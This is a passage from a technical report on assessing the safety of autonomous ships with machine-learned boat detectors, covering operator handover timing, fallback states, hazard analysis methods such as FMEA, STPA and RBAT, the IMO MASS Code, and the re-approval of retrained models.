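If the operator fails in 2% of handovers, the total falls from 25 to 7. If the operator fails in 20%, the total stays at 25, so the handovers bring no improvement. In the canal experiment, operators given 20 seconds were too late in 37.5% of cases, averaged across the four conditions, while those given 60 seconds were never too late. These figures do not apply directly to larger ships, but they show that the proposal can help or harm depending on how early the model alerts the operator.

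A more cautious model is not always safer. Suppose a lower threshold makes the model hand over 200 encounters, including 23 of the 25 it would mishandle. If the operator fails in a fraction *q* of handovers, the total is now 2 + 200*q* errors. At a 2% failure rate, this gives 6 errors, slightly fewer than under the original threshold. At 5%, it gives 12, compared with 10 originally. The model would have handled most of the extra encounters correctly, and each handover gives the operator a chance to make a mistake. More frequent calls may also make the operator slower to respond.

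The five errors that the model makes with high confidence, like the swimmers that a network mistook for water on the LaRS dataset, trigger no call to the operator, so they remain however well the operator manages handovers. The operator has to notice them without help, and supervisors of three ferries who had 20 seconds to do this always failed. Catching such errors requires an independent alarm, such as the comparison of radar and camera described earlier.

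The model's uncertainty also tends to be high when a boat is far away and covers few pixels. If the system calls the operator about every distant object, it will produce many needless alarms. If it waits for a clearer image, it may use up the time the operator needs. A designer could set a deadline for the alarm as well as an uncertainty threshold. The 62-second budget leaves about 52 seconds for the operator after the software has done its part. With a 20-second margin added, the alarm must sound while the vessels are still about 1,300 metres apart, even if the model's uncertainty is expected to fall soon.

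Murray and colleagues call for extensive testing of whether models can detect their own limitations and hand over control safely. Such tests should count confident errors and late requests for handover separately. Confident errors require better detection or an independent check, while late requests may need only an earlier alarm.

### What the operator needs to see

A good explanation can shorten a handover, but a long one can delay it. At a normal reading speed of four words a second, a 40-word message takes ten seconds to read. That is acceptable when 88 seconds are available, but it takes up more than a third of the time when only 27 are.

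In their most stressful emergency, 27 of 37 surveyed captains found the junior officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge's alarms and messages effective. Wróbel and colleagues point out that people can pass on information that does not fit a standard message. A remote operator taking over an uncrewed ship would have no colleague on board to ask.

A useful alarm could start with the object's direction and distance, the time left and how the ship is responding. "Unknown object, 10 degrees to starboard, 80 seconds, slowing" takes about two seconds to read. The display should also show who has control. Camera images, heat maps and reasons for the classification can follow if the operator has time.

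The review of automation transparency suggests displays that show collision risk on a chart and name the COLREG rule behind each proposed manoeuvre. It also proposes adjusting the amount of explanation to a real-time estimate of the operator's mental load. This could prevent overload, but a wrong estimate might hide information just when the operator needs it. A display that changes by itself also takes longer to learn than one that keeps each item in the same place.

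Explanations should help operators judge when to trust the system, and general questions about trust cannot show whether explanations do this. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Jirak and colleagues showed 66 mariners and nautical students two simulated encounters, one simple and one in dense traffic. Respondents first judged the situation themselves, then saw the assistant's decision with scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

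Respondents generally found the assistant's output easy to understand. They trusted it cautiously, and to almost the same degree in both encounters. They said they mostly had not changed their plans after seeing its advice, but most had already judged the situation correctly, so this does not mean they resisted the advice. The survey could not measure over-trust because the assistant never gave a wrong answer. A future experiment could include a few wrong recommendations and count how often people follow them with and without an explanation.

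### What the ship does while it waits

If the operator might respond too late or not at all, the ship has to do something safe by itself. The MASS Code requires a predefined fallback state, but the best one depends on the ship's surroundings.

| Fallback | Advantage | Danger in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Keep course and speed | Other crews can predict the ship's path | The ship may be heading for a boat it has not detected |
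| Slow down | The operator gains time | Ships behind may have to avoid it, and its rudder becomes less effective |
| Stop and hold position | The ship no longer approaches fixed obstacles | It may block a channel or lie in another vessel's path |
| Anchor | The ship can stay in place without engine power | It needs suitable depth and room to swing |
| Move away from the hazard | The distance increases | The manoeuvre depends on perception that may have just failed |

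Stopping can create a hazard. In the Trondheim scenario, stopping for the first boat put the ferry in the path of the second. The research craft on Lake Erie was holding its position when the motor yacht collided with it. Holding position is safe only if other vessels can see the ship and have room to avoid it.

Slowing down gains only a little time. If the cargo ship in the time budget could drop from 12 knots to 6 at once, the closing speed would fall from 22 knots to 16, and the time available after detection at 1,500 metres would rise from 88 seconds to about 121. A real ship slows gradually, so the gain would be smaller. The ship should therefore begin to slow when the alarm sounds, without waiting to see whether the operator answers. But if the COLREGs require it to keep its course and speed while another vessel gives way, a sudden change could confuse that vessel's crew.

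*Foundation models on the bridge* proposes a more flexible fallback, in which a general model chooses the manoeuvre. The operator can override the model immediately with a joystick. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, the model agreed with human judgements more often than rules based only on geometry did, and it kept the vessel further from fires. A live harbour trial showed that the whole sequence of alert, manoeuvre and handover could work on the water.

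That trial does not show how often the sequence fails. The faster models in the study produced output in under ten seconds, but the gap between vessels closing at 22 knots would shrink by up to 113 metres in that time. The approach therefore suits a slow harbour craft better than a fast ship that detects a hazard late.

Designers can choose a different fallback for each part of the route. In open water with little traffic, the ship might stop and wait for the operator. In a narrow channel, it might continue slowly to a wider stretch and stop there, if it can still determine its position and detect the vessels ahead.

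## How do assessors identify these risks?

Designers can plan a fallback only for a failure that someone has foreseen. To identify possible failures before a ship sails, assessors use expert workshops, software FMEA, STPA and, in Europe, a method called RBAT. Suppose they use each method to assess how a remotely supervised cargo ship entering a harbour detects a small boat and gives way to it.

### What a workshop of experts finds

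In a hazard workshop, people with different knowledge of the ship go through a voyage phase by phase and ask what could go wrong. The Japan Ship Technology Research Association's *Risk analysis procedure for MASS*, written for the MEGURI2040 programme, suggests inviting owners, shipbuilders, designers and experts on the system's safety and operation. Navigators, engineers and ship inspectors can join as needed. Before the workshop, the organisers describe the system's functions, its operational design domain and how work is divided between software and people.

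The group examines only what differs from a conventional ship, including old equipment used in new ways, such as a radar that no officer watches any more.

Workshops are good at finding local hazards that the software's documentation would not mention. For example, a captain might point out that rowing clubs train at the harbour mouth on Saturday mornings, often in mist.

Participants then rate each accident scenario. In the Japanese procedure, one extra point means ten times as frequent or ten times as harmful. An event that happens once a year in a fleet of 1,000 ships has a frequency index of 3, and a single death has a severity index of 3. The risk index is their sum, here 6, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying frequency *F* by severity *S*:

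log *R* = log *F* + log *S*.

The group agrees beforehand which totals require action.

The frequency rating for a missed boat may be little more than a guess. The ship in the earlier invented example meets 200 boats a year on a collision course, and when it fails to detect one, the other boat avoids it in 39 of 40 cases. The frequency index is about 3.7 if the detector misses one boat in 1,000, and 4.7 if it misses one in 100. A captain with 30 years at sea who has never sailed with the detector has no basis for choosing between these figures. The workshop therefore needs someone who has tested the detector and knows what is in its training data.

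### Software FMEA, one module at a time

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), assessors divide a system into parts, list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* (2023), by Yang, Zhu and colleagues from Dalian Maritime University and NTNU, applies this method to navigation software. The paper uses "navigation" in the narrow control-engineering sense of working out where the ship and other objects are.

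| Module | Sub-modules |
|---|---|
| Guidance | Route planning, route optimisation, local replanning, collision risk analysis, collision avoidance |
| Navigation | Estimating the ship's position and speed, estimating its attitude, obstacle detection, assessing the surroundings, data fusion, collision prediction |
| Control | Roll reduction, holding position, course, speed, path following, trajectory tracking |

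Such software has no standard architecture, so the researchers based the division on the literature and expert knowledge. They found this time-consuming and suggested that the industry consider a standard. They then analysed one sub-module, obstacle detection, and found seven failure modes. The small-boat examples in the table are illustrative.

| Failure mode | Example with a small boat | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
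|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | A sailing boat is labelled as a motorboat | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Inadequate coverage | The boat approaches through a blind spot | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Missed detection | The boat does not register at all | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Delay | The report comes too late for a turn | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Worse performance in adverse conditions | Rain shortens the detection range | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
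| Unstable algorithm | The boat keeps appearing and disappearing | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| False detection | The ship turns to avoid a wave | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The last column is the risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability.

A high detectability score means the fault is hard to find in testing. Severity and detectability run from 1 to 5 and occurrence from 1 to 3, so the highest possible RPN is 75.

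Four experts supplied the scores: a captain, a chief mate and two associate professors, one of whom had developed software. Yang and colleagues describe the scoring as only a demonstration, so the scores do not show that wrong classification is more dangerous than missed detection.

### Why the RPN can mislead

The scores are ranks, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Many industries use scales from 1 to 10, where a failure scored 8 × 2 × 5 and another scored 4 × 4 × 5 both get an RPN of 80. If a severity of 8 stands for several deaths and 4 for a dented hull, the first failure is far worse, yet both get the same priority. The Japanese risk index avoids this problem because each of its points represents a fixed factor of ten. Assessors who use the RPN can reduce the problem by reviewing every failure with a high severity, whatever its total.

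Small changes in the scores also alter the ranking. On the scale used by Yang and colleagues, having no experience with a feature is a reason to give it the highest occurrence score. If the assessors had applied that to missed detections by a new network, the RPN would have risen from 16 to 24, level with wrong classification. The detectability score of 2 is also questionable, because it means that testing against the requirements would reveal the fault, and such tests will not reveal a missed kayak if nobody wrote a requirement about kayaks. With an occurrence of 3 and a detectability of 4, the RPN for missed detection would be 48, twice the next highest in the table.

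Some failure modes also overlap. Fog appears as a cause of missed detection (severity 4), and poor visibility as a cause of worse performance in adverse conditions (severity 2). An assessor could therefore give the same undetected boat either score.

The severity scale is poorly suited to collisions with small boats because its levels describe damage to the system and its mission. A cargo ship that runs down a kayak may suffer little damage. For this function, the scale should also cover deaths and injuries outside the ship.

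Even with better scores, assessors using FMEA mostly consider one cause at a time. They could list mist and unfamiliar wooden hulls in separate rows without noticing that the detector fails only when the two occur together.

### STPA and errors without a failed part

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses people want to prevent and works back to the commands and information that could lead to them. It treats the ship as a set of controllers, including software and people, that send instructions and receive feedback. In this model, an accident can result from an unsafe interaction even if every part works as specified.

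Suppose a detector examines one picture a second, and waves hide a rowing boat in every third picture. The detector finds the boat whenever it is visible. To suppress false alarms, the tracking software accepts an object only after three detections in a row. Both programs meet their specifications, but the tracking software never reports the boat to the planner. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) that examined each program separately could easily overlook this.

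Yang and colleagues went through STPA in four steps:

1. They defined three losses: casualties among the crew, damage to or loss of the ship, and damage to the environment. The hazards that could lead to them were another vessel or a fixed obstacle entering the ship's safety zone.
2. They drew the control structure, which shows what information and commands pass between the software modules. Obstacle detection receives processed sensor data and passes the type, position, speed and heading of each obstacle to collision prediction.
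3. They looked for unsafe control actions by asking what would happen if the information was missing, wrong, late or out of date.
4. For each unsafe control action, they looked for scenarios that could cause it. If the report of an obstacle is late, for example, the sensor data may have arrived late, the detection algorithm may have taken too long, or the finished result may have been held up.

The list of losses leaves out the people in the other boat. When a cargo ship encounters a rowing boat, the rowers are the most likely to die, and if the ship has no crew, they may be the only people at risk. An assessor of this function would have to add them to the list before continuing.

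The study's tables list 7 unsafe control actions and 21 loss scenarios, although its text gives totals of 10 and 20. The next table compares these results with those of the FMEA.

| Problem | Software FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle missed | Yes | Yes |
| Obstacle reported where there is none | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong type of obstacle | Yes | Yes |
| Report too late | Yes | Yes |
| Obstacle detected at one moment and missed at another | As an effect of an unstable algorithm | Yes |
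| Incomplete information about an obstacle | No | Yes |
| Information not updated | No | Yes |
| Worse performance in adverse conditions | Yes | Not as a separate item |
| Blind spots | Yes | Not as a separate item |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other, and the table broadly supports this. But they count inconsistent detection as a risk identified only through STPA, although they list it as an effect in their FMEA. The same team did both analyses, so one may have influenced the other.

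The detailed analysis does not cover the manoeuvre, but the same questions apply to an order to turn. The planner might give no order, order a turn for a boat that is not there, order a turn too late or end it too soon. It might end the turn too soon if the boat disappears behind a mast and the tracker drops it. The ship would then return to its old course before the boat is clear.

The remote operator is also a controller, so an STPA that covers only the software would miss unsafe human control actions. According to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, these actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

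### From lists to a Bayesian network

FMEA and STPA produce lists, which do not show how likely an accident is or how several causes combine. A Bayesian network can represent both. Each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether visibility is poor, and arrows run from causes to effects. A table at each node gives the probability of its states for every combination of its direct causes. Together the tables determine the probability of any combination of events:

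*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = Π *P*(*x*ᵢ | direct causes of *x*ᵢ).

Yang and colleagues built such a network from their two lists. In it, causes such as poor visibility and software bugs lead to failure modes and unsafe control actions, which lead to hazards and then to losses. They merged entries where both methods had found the same problem. They also added tests and other safeguards as nodes. The STPA alone would not have supplied these, because it is a worst-case analysis and assumes that safeguards may fail.

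Merging simplifies the network but can discard important differences. One node combines false detections with wrong classifications, although the experts gave them severities of 1 and 4. The node for comprehensive software testing has only two states, "exist" and "not exist", so a test programme that included no kayaks could count as comprehensive.

The researchers could not get enough data to fill in the probabilities in their network, so it shows which events could lead to a collision but not how likely a collision is. They plan to use expert judgement to estimate the probabilities.

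A small network shows what the numbers would add. All the figures here are invented. Visibility is poor in 10% of encounters. The detector misses 20% of boats in poor visibility and 1% otherwise. The ship manoeuvres late in 60% of encounters with a missed boat and in 2% of the rest. The probability of a missed detection is then

0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.029,

and the probability of a late manoeuvre is

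0.029 × 0.60 + 0.971 × 0.02 ≈ 0.037.

The network can also take account of new information. If the ship's instruments show poor visibility, the probability of a late manoeuvre rises to

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.136.

Assessors can also use it to reason from an outcome back to its possible causes. If investigators know only that a manoeuvre was late, the probability that visibility was poor is 0.10 × 0.136 / 0.037, or about 37%.

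With the same software, the overall probability of a late manoeuvre rises from 3.7% to 5.9% on a foggier route, where visibility is poor in 30% of encounters. Assessors would miss this increase if they used a single failure rate for the detector.

The answer also depends on which arrows the assessor draws. In this network, poor visibility delays the ship only by causing missed detections. But fog might also make a remote operator slower to judge the situation. Suppose that in fog the ship manoeuvres late for 90% of the boats the detector misses and 10% of those it detects. The probability of a late manoeuvre in fog is then 26%, almost twice the earlier figure. Better data on the detector would not reveal the missing arrow from fog to the operator.

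### Where the probabilities come from

Some researchers have quantified the risk of a whole ship. In *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge*, Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues (2023) studied B ZERO, a German system that is meant to navigate a cargo ship for up to eight hours without an officer on the bridge. To compare the system with a conventional watch, they used fault trees, which show how basic failures combine into larger ones, and event trees, which follow a sequence such as a missed ship, a failed takeover and a collision.

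| Failure | Probability |
|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.00023 |
| Camera hardware | 0.0026 |
| Human error | 0.023 |
| Collision-avoidance software | 0.026 |
| Takeover through the operator's interface | 0.048 |

The software figures came from early component tests and expert opinion. The figure for object detection is about one failure in 4,400. The best network in the LaRS benchmark missed one moving obstacle in five. The two are not directly comparable, because LaRS uses difficult single images from all kinds of water, while B ZERO is intended for the open sea and the ship also has radar and AIS. But they show why an assessor should ask what kind of boat, light and weather a failure probability applies to.

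Multiplying such figures gives the wrong combined probability if the events are not independent. If an assessor treated a missed ship and a failed takeover as independent, the chance of both would be 0.00023 × 0.048, or about one in 91,000. But if the automation has not detected the other ship, it may never prompt the operator to take over. The takeover then fails almost every time, and the combined chance is close to one in 4,400, about 20 times as high. An event tree can represent this dependence, but only if the assessor uses the probability of a failed takeover when the other ship is undetected.

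Other teams have combined STPA with quantitative models. *A risk assessment of an autonomous navigation system* uses STPA and a Bayesian network to compute risk levels for a system under development and assess possible safeguards. Better data could make such models more reliable. For example, records of how quickly real crews respond could replace guesses about takeovers in the 2026 project on an unattended bridge for an ore carrier.

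### RBAT and the number of independent safeguards

EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, took a different approach. Between 2020 and 2024 it had DNV develop the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) to help national authorities analyse and approve early designs. Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2024), in *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*, divide it into 19 steps. Applied to a missed kayak, the main ones are:

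1. The assessors choose a function and go through eight guidewords, such as "not provided" and "too early/late". Here the perception system provides no information about the kayak.
2. They consider six kinds of cause, including hardware failures, design errors and the environment. Eight guidewords and six causes give 48 combinations for each function, but assessors can merge those that have the same consequences and safeguards.
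3. They estimate how often the ship meets kayaks in each phase of the voyage. Exposure is low if kayaks are present for less than 1% of the time, medium up to 10% and high above that.
4. They rate the worst outcome if no safeguard works. A speed limit of 5 knots may reduce a collision between two ships to injuries, but hitting a small craft at that speed could still kill.
5. They count the safeguards that could prevent the collision.
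6. They combine exposure, severity and safeguards into a low, medium or high risk.

The assessors normally do not estimate how often the software fails. *RBAT Part 3* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024) lists this as one of the tool's strengths. For learned components, such an estimate would often be guesswork.

Assessors are most rigorous when deciding which safeguards count. They rate the effectiveness of a component's checks on itself as "moderate" at most. One independent safeguard that works regardless of the cause normally raises this to "medium", and two raise it to "high". A person can take part in several safeguards, but assessors may not count more safeguards than there are independent ways to detect the danger.

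This rule is well suited to undetected boats. The method description lists eight fallbacks for loss of control or poor navigation, from automatic evasive action to an emergency shutdown of the thrusters. Assessors give no credit for joystick control or shutdown in the kayak case, because nobody will use them to avoid a kayak they haven't noticed. A radar alarm may not help either, since radar can miss a kayak. Kvinnesland and colleagues point out that the remaining risk may therefore be higher for kayaks than for other ships, although the autonomous ship meets kayaks less often and a collision with one would kill fewer people.

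If the system misses a kayak because its training data contained none, an operator watching the camera picture might still recognise it, but the operator could not see a kayak through a salt-covered lens. Assessors can therefore treat the two causes separately and count the operator as a safeguard only when the kayak is visible in the picture. For the salt-covered lens, the ship needs another sensor that can detect kayaks.

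RBAT is less useful for comparing detectors. Assessors use their judgement to decide only whether a safeguard qualifies, so a second detector that misses one kayak in five could count as much as one that misses one in 500. They could avoid this by requiring a learned safeguard to reach a minimum recall at a given distance before it counts.

### What the methods miss in learned components

Assessors cannot find a gap in the training data by looking for faulty code. Yang and colleagues list too little variety in the training data as a possible cause of wrong classification. They do not list it as a cause of missed detections, although the kayak results on SMD-Plus suggest that it can cause those too. They acknowledge that wrong labels, biased data handling and the choice of algorithm also create risks, and that their framework does not fully cover the risks specific to AI.

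One remedy is to analyse how the model was developed as well as the finished software. The table gives example entries for such an FMEA.

| Stage | Fault | Effect at sea | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | No rowing boats in mist | The detector misses them in mist | Film rowing boats in mist and measure recall |
| Labelling | Annotators skip faint boats | The detector ignores distant boats | Have someone else label whole pictures afresh |
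| Setting the threshold | Developers raise it to reduce false alarms | Boats with low scores disappear | Compare recall for each type of boat before and after |
| Installation | The ship's camera differs from the one used in training | All scores may fall | Test with the ship's own camera |
| Updating | New training data comes mostly from calm days | Detection gets worse in waves | Repeat the earlier tests in waves |

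Assessors can extend STPA in a similar way by including the developers in the control structure. Releasing an update is then a control action. It is unsafe if the developers have not repeated the tests, or if the update comes long after crews reported boats that the system failed to detect. Assessors would also check that such reports reach the developers.

Assessors also face the difficulty that software does not fail at random like hardware. Kvinnesland and colleagues explain that design faults are typically present from the first day but remain hidden until particular circumstances occur. If a detector that is no longer being trained misses a wooden boat in a certain light, it will normally miss it again when given the same image. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often the ship meets such boats in such light. A second copy of the detector protects against a broken processor, but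 it has the same design fault.

Because the risk changes with conditions, some researchers want the ship to recalculate it during the voyage. In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues propose turning the results of an STPA into a Bayesian network that the ship updates with data from its sensors and other sources. In the invented example above, the ship could slow down when the probability of a late manoeuvre rose to 13.6%. This works only if the system can observe the causes. It can measure fog, but it has no instrument to detect that the next boat will be of an unfamiliar type.

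### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine results that a table of risks lists separately. General guidance already exists for autonomous systems in complex environments, including a method called SACE. Under RBAT, owners who believe that a control function is more reliable than the tool assumes can try to justify this in an assurance case, which is essentially a safety case.

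For the harbour ship, the main claim might be that it gives way in time to small boats in daylight when visibility exceeds one nautical mile. The claim would rest on others:

- The hazard analysis covers the boats that use the harbour. The evidence could be local traffic counts and the workshop's records.
- The detector finds at least 99% of each type of boat early enough. As in the kayak calculation, this takes 299 independent encounters without a miss for each type.
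- The planner gives way correctly once it knows about a boat. The evidence could be simulated encounters with realistic errors in position and speed.
- The ship recognises when visibility falls below the limit, and slows down in time. Trials at sea could test this.

Laying out the argument makes gaps easier to see. For example, if all the test boats were motorboats, the evidence does not support the claim about rowing boats, even if the average score is high. Assessors can also link each result to a software version, so that after an update they can see which evidence they need to renew.

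A safety case can be persuasive even when it is wrong. Its writers usually want approval, so they may look harder for evidence in favour than against. An independent reviewer could take each claim and try to find a boat, a kind of weather or a fault that would make it false. The reviewer should also be able to choose new tests, because the developers may have tuned the system to pass the old ones.

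### Would another team find the same hazards?

There is little evidence on whether two teams would identify the same hazards on the same ship, as existing comparisons are mostly between methods. *Risk Analysis of Autonomous Ships* describes an assessment of 35 methods that might supplement System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), seven of which were judged the most useful. Nearly all the applicable methods added information that STPA alone had not provided, but the results varied greatly between methods, and combining them in one quantitative model was difficult. The choice of method therefore affects which hazards assessors find, and a single method is unlikely to be enough.

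*Hazard identification and risk analysis of maritime autonomous surface ships* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 62 papers published up to November 2022, of which only 23 analysed risk systematically. It also describes an earlier review that compared 29 hazard analysis methods against a list of criteria and judged STPA effective for assessing safety during design. That comparison is useful for choosing a method but does not show how many real hazards each would find.

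To measure agreement, an authority could have two teams review the same documents separately. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, the other finds 25, and 15 appear on both lists. Then 15 hazards are only on the first list and 10 are only on the second. The method used earlier to estimate how many boats officers and software both miss also applies here, and gives an estimate of 15 × 10 / 15 = 10 hazards that neither team found. The true number could be much higher, because two teams of mariners may both overlook the same mislabelled training data.

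Assessors can also use simulators to identify risks. A Swedish project led by the research institute RISE set out to develop a method for this, starting with a workshop in which experts listed possible hazards. An authority could also plant known faults in a test version of a ship's software, such as a detector trained without examples of rowing boats, and count how many each team of assessors finds. It could then check whether a different method would have found the rest.

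## What do the rules require, and what happens when a model changes?

Assessors can keep an unsafe ship in port only if the rules give them grounds. A ship on international voyages needs approval from the maritime authority of its flag state, the country where it is registered. IMO calls this authority the Administration. Many Administrations delegate technical work to classification societies.

### The MASS Code and its timetable

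IMO adopted the MASS Code in May 2026 and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. The Code is voluntary, so its provisions use "should", but they are in effect requirements for a ship whose flag state applies them.

The Code covers cargo ships that fall under the first chapter of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, when the flag state considers existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It applies to each autonomous or remotely operated function, even if a crew on board does everything else. It excludes warships and government ships in non-commercial service. For ships of less than 500 gross tonnage, IMO asks governments to apply it only "as far as practicable". Much of the experience described earlier therefore comes from craft outside the Code's normal scope, including the US Navy's drone boats, NOAA's research craft and the Trondheim passenger ferry.

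According to IMO (2026), work on a mandatory version will start in 2028, and IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations thought this schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept its target but accepted that it might have to reconsider.

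### What the Code requires of learned components

The Code refers only to software, in keeping with its principle of technology neutrality. It never mentions machine learning or artificial intelligence, although IMO's press release describes the ships as "AI-enabled".

The Code also sets no numerical standard for detecting boats or avoiding collisions. Its nearest equivalent for software is that ships should keep their logs for at least 30 days. The template for describing a ship's limits gives "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles" as its traffic example, and the designers have to supply X.

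| Subject | Main requirement | Left open for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Explicit limits for each system | Whether the limits must name the types of boat it can detect |
| Data | Accuracy, integrity and quality | Whether this covers training images |
| Testing | Simulation, followed by tests of components, their integration and the whole system | How many encounters, and with which boats |
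| Explainability | Transparent and explainable software for all decisions | What counts as explaining a network's output |
| Robustness | Consistent performance in a variety of circumstances | How much performance may drop in rain |
| Human control | Ample time and sufficient information to take over | How many seconds are ample |
| Unintended bias | Design that prevents it | What bias means on a ship |

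The provisions on risk assessment cite STPA and RBAT among possible methods. They cover systematic failures, which IMO defines as the result of inadequate work processes at any stage of a system's life. Assessors therefore have good grounds to treat a gap in the training data as a hazard, for example when developers forget to film kayaks. The assessment should also cover foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, such as heavy rain that weakens both camera and radar.

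The opening paragraph on risk assessment lists risks to people on board, the environment and the ship, but omits risks to people in other boats. Other provisions do protect them. For example, a fallback state should avoid harm to human life and other ships. An assessor can cite these provisions to justify including a kayaker in the analysis.

A fallback state should also not create an "intolerable risk", which IMO defines as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable. That definition is circular, so an assessor can't use it to decide whether a ship may stop in a busy channel.

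The provision on data quality is a single sentence about data management systems, and a supplier could argue that it concerns only the data the ship handles at sea. The chapter on software is more useful because it calls for auditable data sources and methods, so an authority can ask where the training images came from and who labelled them.

Taken literally, the provision on explainability would rule out most neural networks, because nobody can fully explain each of their outputs. Leite Neves da Luz (2026), in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, suggests a more practical reading, in which people must be able to judge whether an output is reliable within the system's ODD but need not reconstruct every step of the calculation. Even this is demanding, because networks make high-confidence errors about unfamiliar boats.

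Unintended bias also gets one sentence and no definition. For a detector, the most useful interpretation is that the detector performs systematically worse on some kinds of boat, such as wooden fishing boats. An authority that adopts this interpretation can ask for the detector's recall on each kind.

The provisions on human control are strict but vague. Operators should always be able and prepared to take over, and should have "ample time" to understand the situation. In the canal experiment, 20 seconds was often too little, and a larger ship could need much longer. Under the Code, remote operators should take part in realistic tests before certification, and these tests would be a good chance to measure how long they need.

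### From design to certificate

Approval under the Code has five steps, which can overlap. For the harbour ship from the previous section, they might work as follows:

1. **Preliminary design.** The company submits a first risk assessment and a concept of operations, a document that describes the ship and how people and software will run it.
2. **Preliminary approval.** The company completes the risk assessment, divides the tasks between people and software, and proposes a test plan. The plan should consider incorrect and unexpected inputs, which could include a type of boat that was missing from the training data.
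3. **Testing.** The company tests the individual systems, usually with simulations, and then the whole ship at sea. Simulation should not replace full-scale tests. A provisional certificate can allow the ship to start work during the trials, in a specified area and for a specified period.
4. **Final approval.** The company shows that the results meet the agreed criteria. After a survey, the ship receives its MASS Safety Certificate.
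5. **Operation.** Surveyors inspect the ship every year and after major modifications.

The company and the Administration agree on the criteria. The basic standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", but IMO does not express this as an accident rate. For the harbour ship, they might agree that the detector must find 99% of rowing boats at 1,200 metres, or they might agree on a lower figure or none at all. The Administration can also accept a different approval process.

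### What classification societies add

Classification societies turn these general aims into documents and tests that a supplier must provide. DNV, ABS and Japan's ClassNK all begin their assessment of autonomous functions with a description of the intended operation and an analysis of its risks.

In 2025, DNV introduced class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships that distinguish decision support, remote control, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. Separate recommended practices cover AI-enabled systems and machine learning. Much like a safety case, these practices use claims supported by evidence, including evidence about data and models. A recommended practice binds a supplier only if a contract or an authority requires it, so a buyer should check whether DNV's assessment of a particular ship included it.

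The evidence and tests that ABS requires for an autonomous or remotely controlled function depend on that function's risk. A learned collision-avoidance function would need more evidence than a program that recommends an economical speed, because its errors would normally have worse consequences. In *MASS Momentum*, ABS vice president Kei (2026) sees attention moving from fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations.

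ClassNK's 2020 guidelines cover a system's design, installation and operation. They require developers to define the system's operational design domain (ODD) and what happens when the ship leaves it. Like the ABS requirements, they focus on the function as a whole. DNV's recommended practices and the Bureau Veritas guidance note on machine learning are more specific about evidence on a model's training data.

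### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act has little direct effect on cargo ships. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside certification under certain EU laws. The marine equipment directive is one of these laws, but the Act's detailed duties do not apply directly to products covered by it or by the laws on cars, trains and aircraft. Instead, when the European Commission sets technical specifications and test standards for marine equipment, it must take into account the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

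The maker of a learned lookout system that counts as marine equipment therefore follows the marine rules, which may later include similar requirements. Other shipboard software will usually fall outside the high-risk category altogether. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes managing road traffic but not managing shipping.

Leisure boats are different because the directive on recreational craft is in the group that the full duties can apply to. Amendments in 2026 postponed those duties for AI in products to August 2028 but did not extend them to cargo ships.

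### Why retraining raises the question of approval again

When developers retrain a detector, it may start to miss objects that the old version found. Suppose the old version finds 950 of 1,000 test boats and the new one finds 960. The new version might find 30 boats that the old one missed and miss 20 that the old one found. If 15 of those 20 are rowing boats, the harbour ship has become more dangerous to rowers even though the detector's overall score has improved.

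The improvement might also be due to chance. McNemar's test compares two versions using only the boats on which they differ. If the new version gains *g* boats and loses *l*, the test calculates

(*g* − *l*)² / (*g* + *l*) = (30 − 20)² / (30 + 20) = 2.

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. An approval authority should therefore ask for a list of gains and losses by type of boat, as well as the two totals.

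Even a better detector can cause errors in the software that uses its output. The new version may give most boats lower scores, so that a threshold of 0.5 filters out boats that used to pass. It may also draw its boxes differently, which changes the distance estimates that reach the planner. Developers have to test the detector, tracker and planner together again, even if they changed only one of them.

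Under the Code, the flag state should carry out an additional survey after a major modification. IMO's examples of such modifications include updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of software. The company should also re-evaluate the concept of operations after any software change and, if the concept changes, repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

A retrained detector can fall outside these triggers. It may be secure, run without crashing and work with every other program, yet fail to detect rowing boats. If the concept of operations stays the same, the company could argue that it does not need to repeat the risk assessment. The Code also calls for testing throughout the software's life but does not specify which tests an update needs.

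IMO's list of examples is open-ended, so administrations can close this gap by stating in the approval that any change to the network's weights counts as a major modification. They should also record the approved software version, since the Code's template for the ship's record has no separate field for it.

### Four ways to handle an update

| Option | Advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | The approved version stays in use | Known faults remain |
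| Retest every new version | Tests can reveal lost abilities | Large, fresh test sets |
| Approve a planned range of changes | Small updates arrive quickly | Much work in advance, and a risk of gradual decline |
| Monitor in service | Evidence comes from real traffic | Computing power, and people to review the results |

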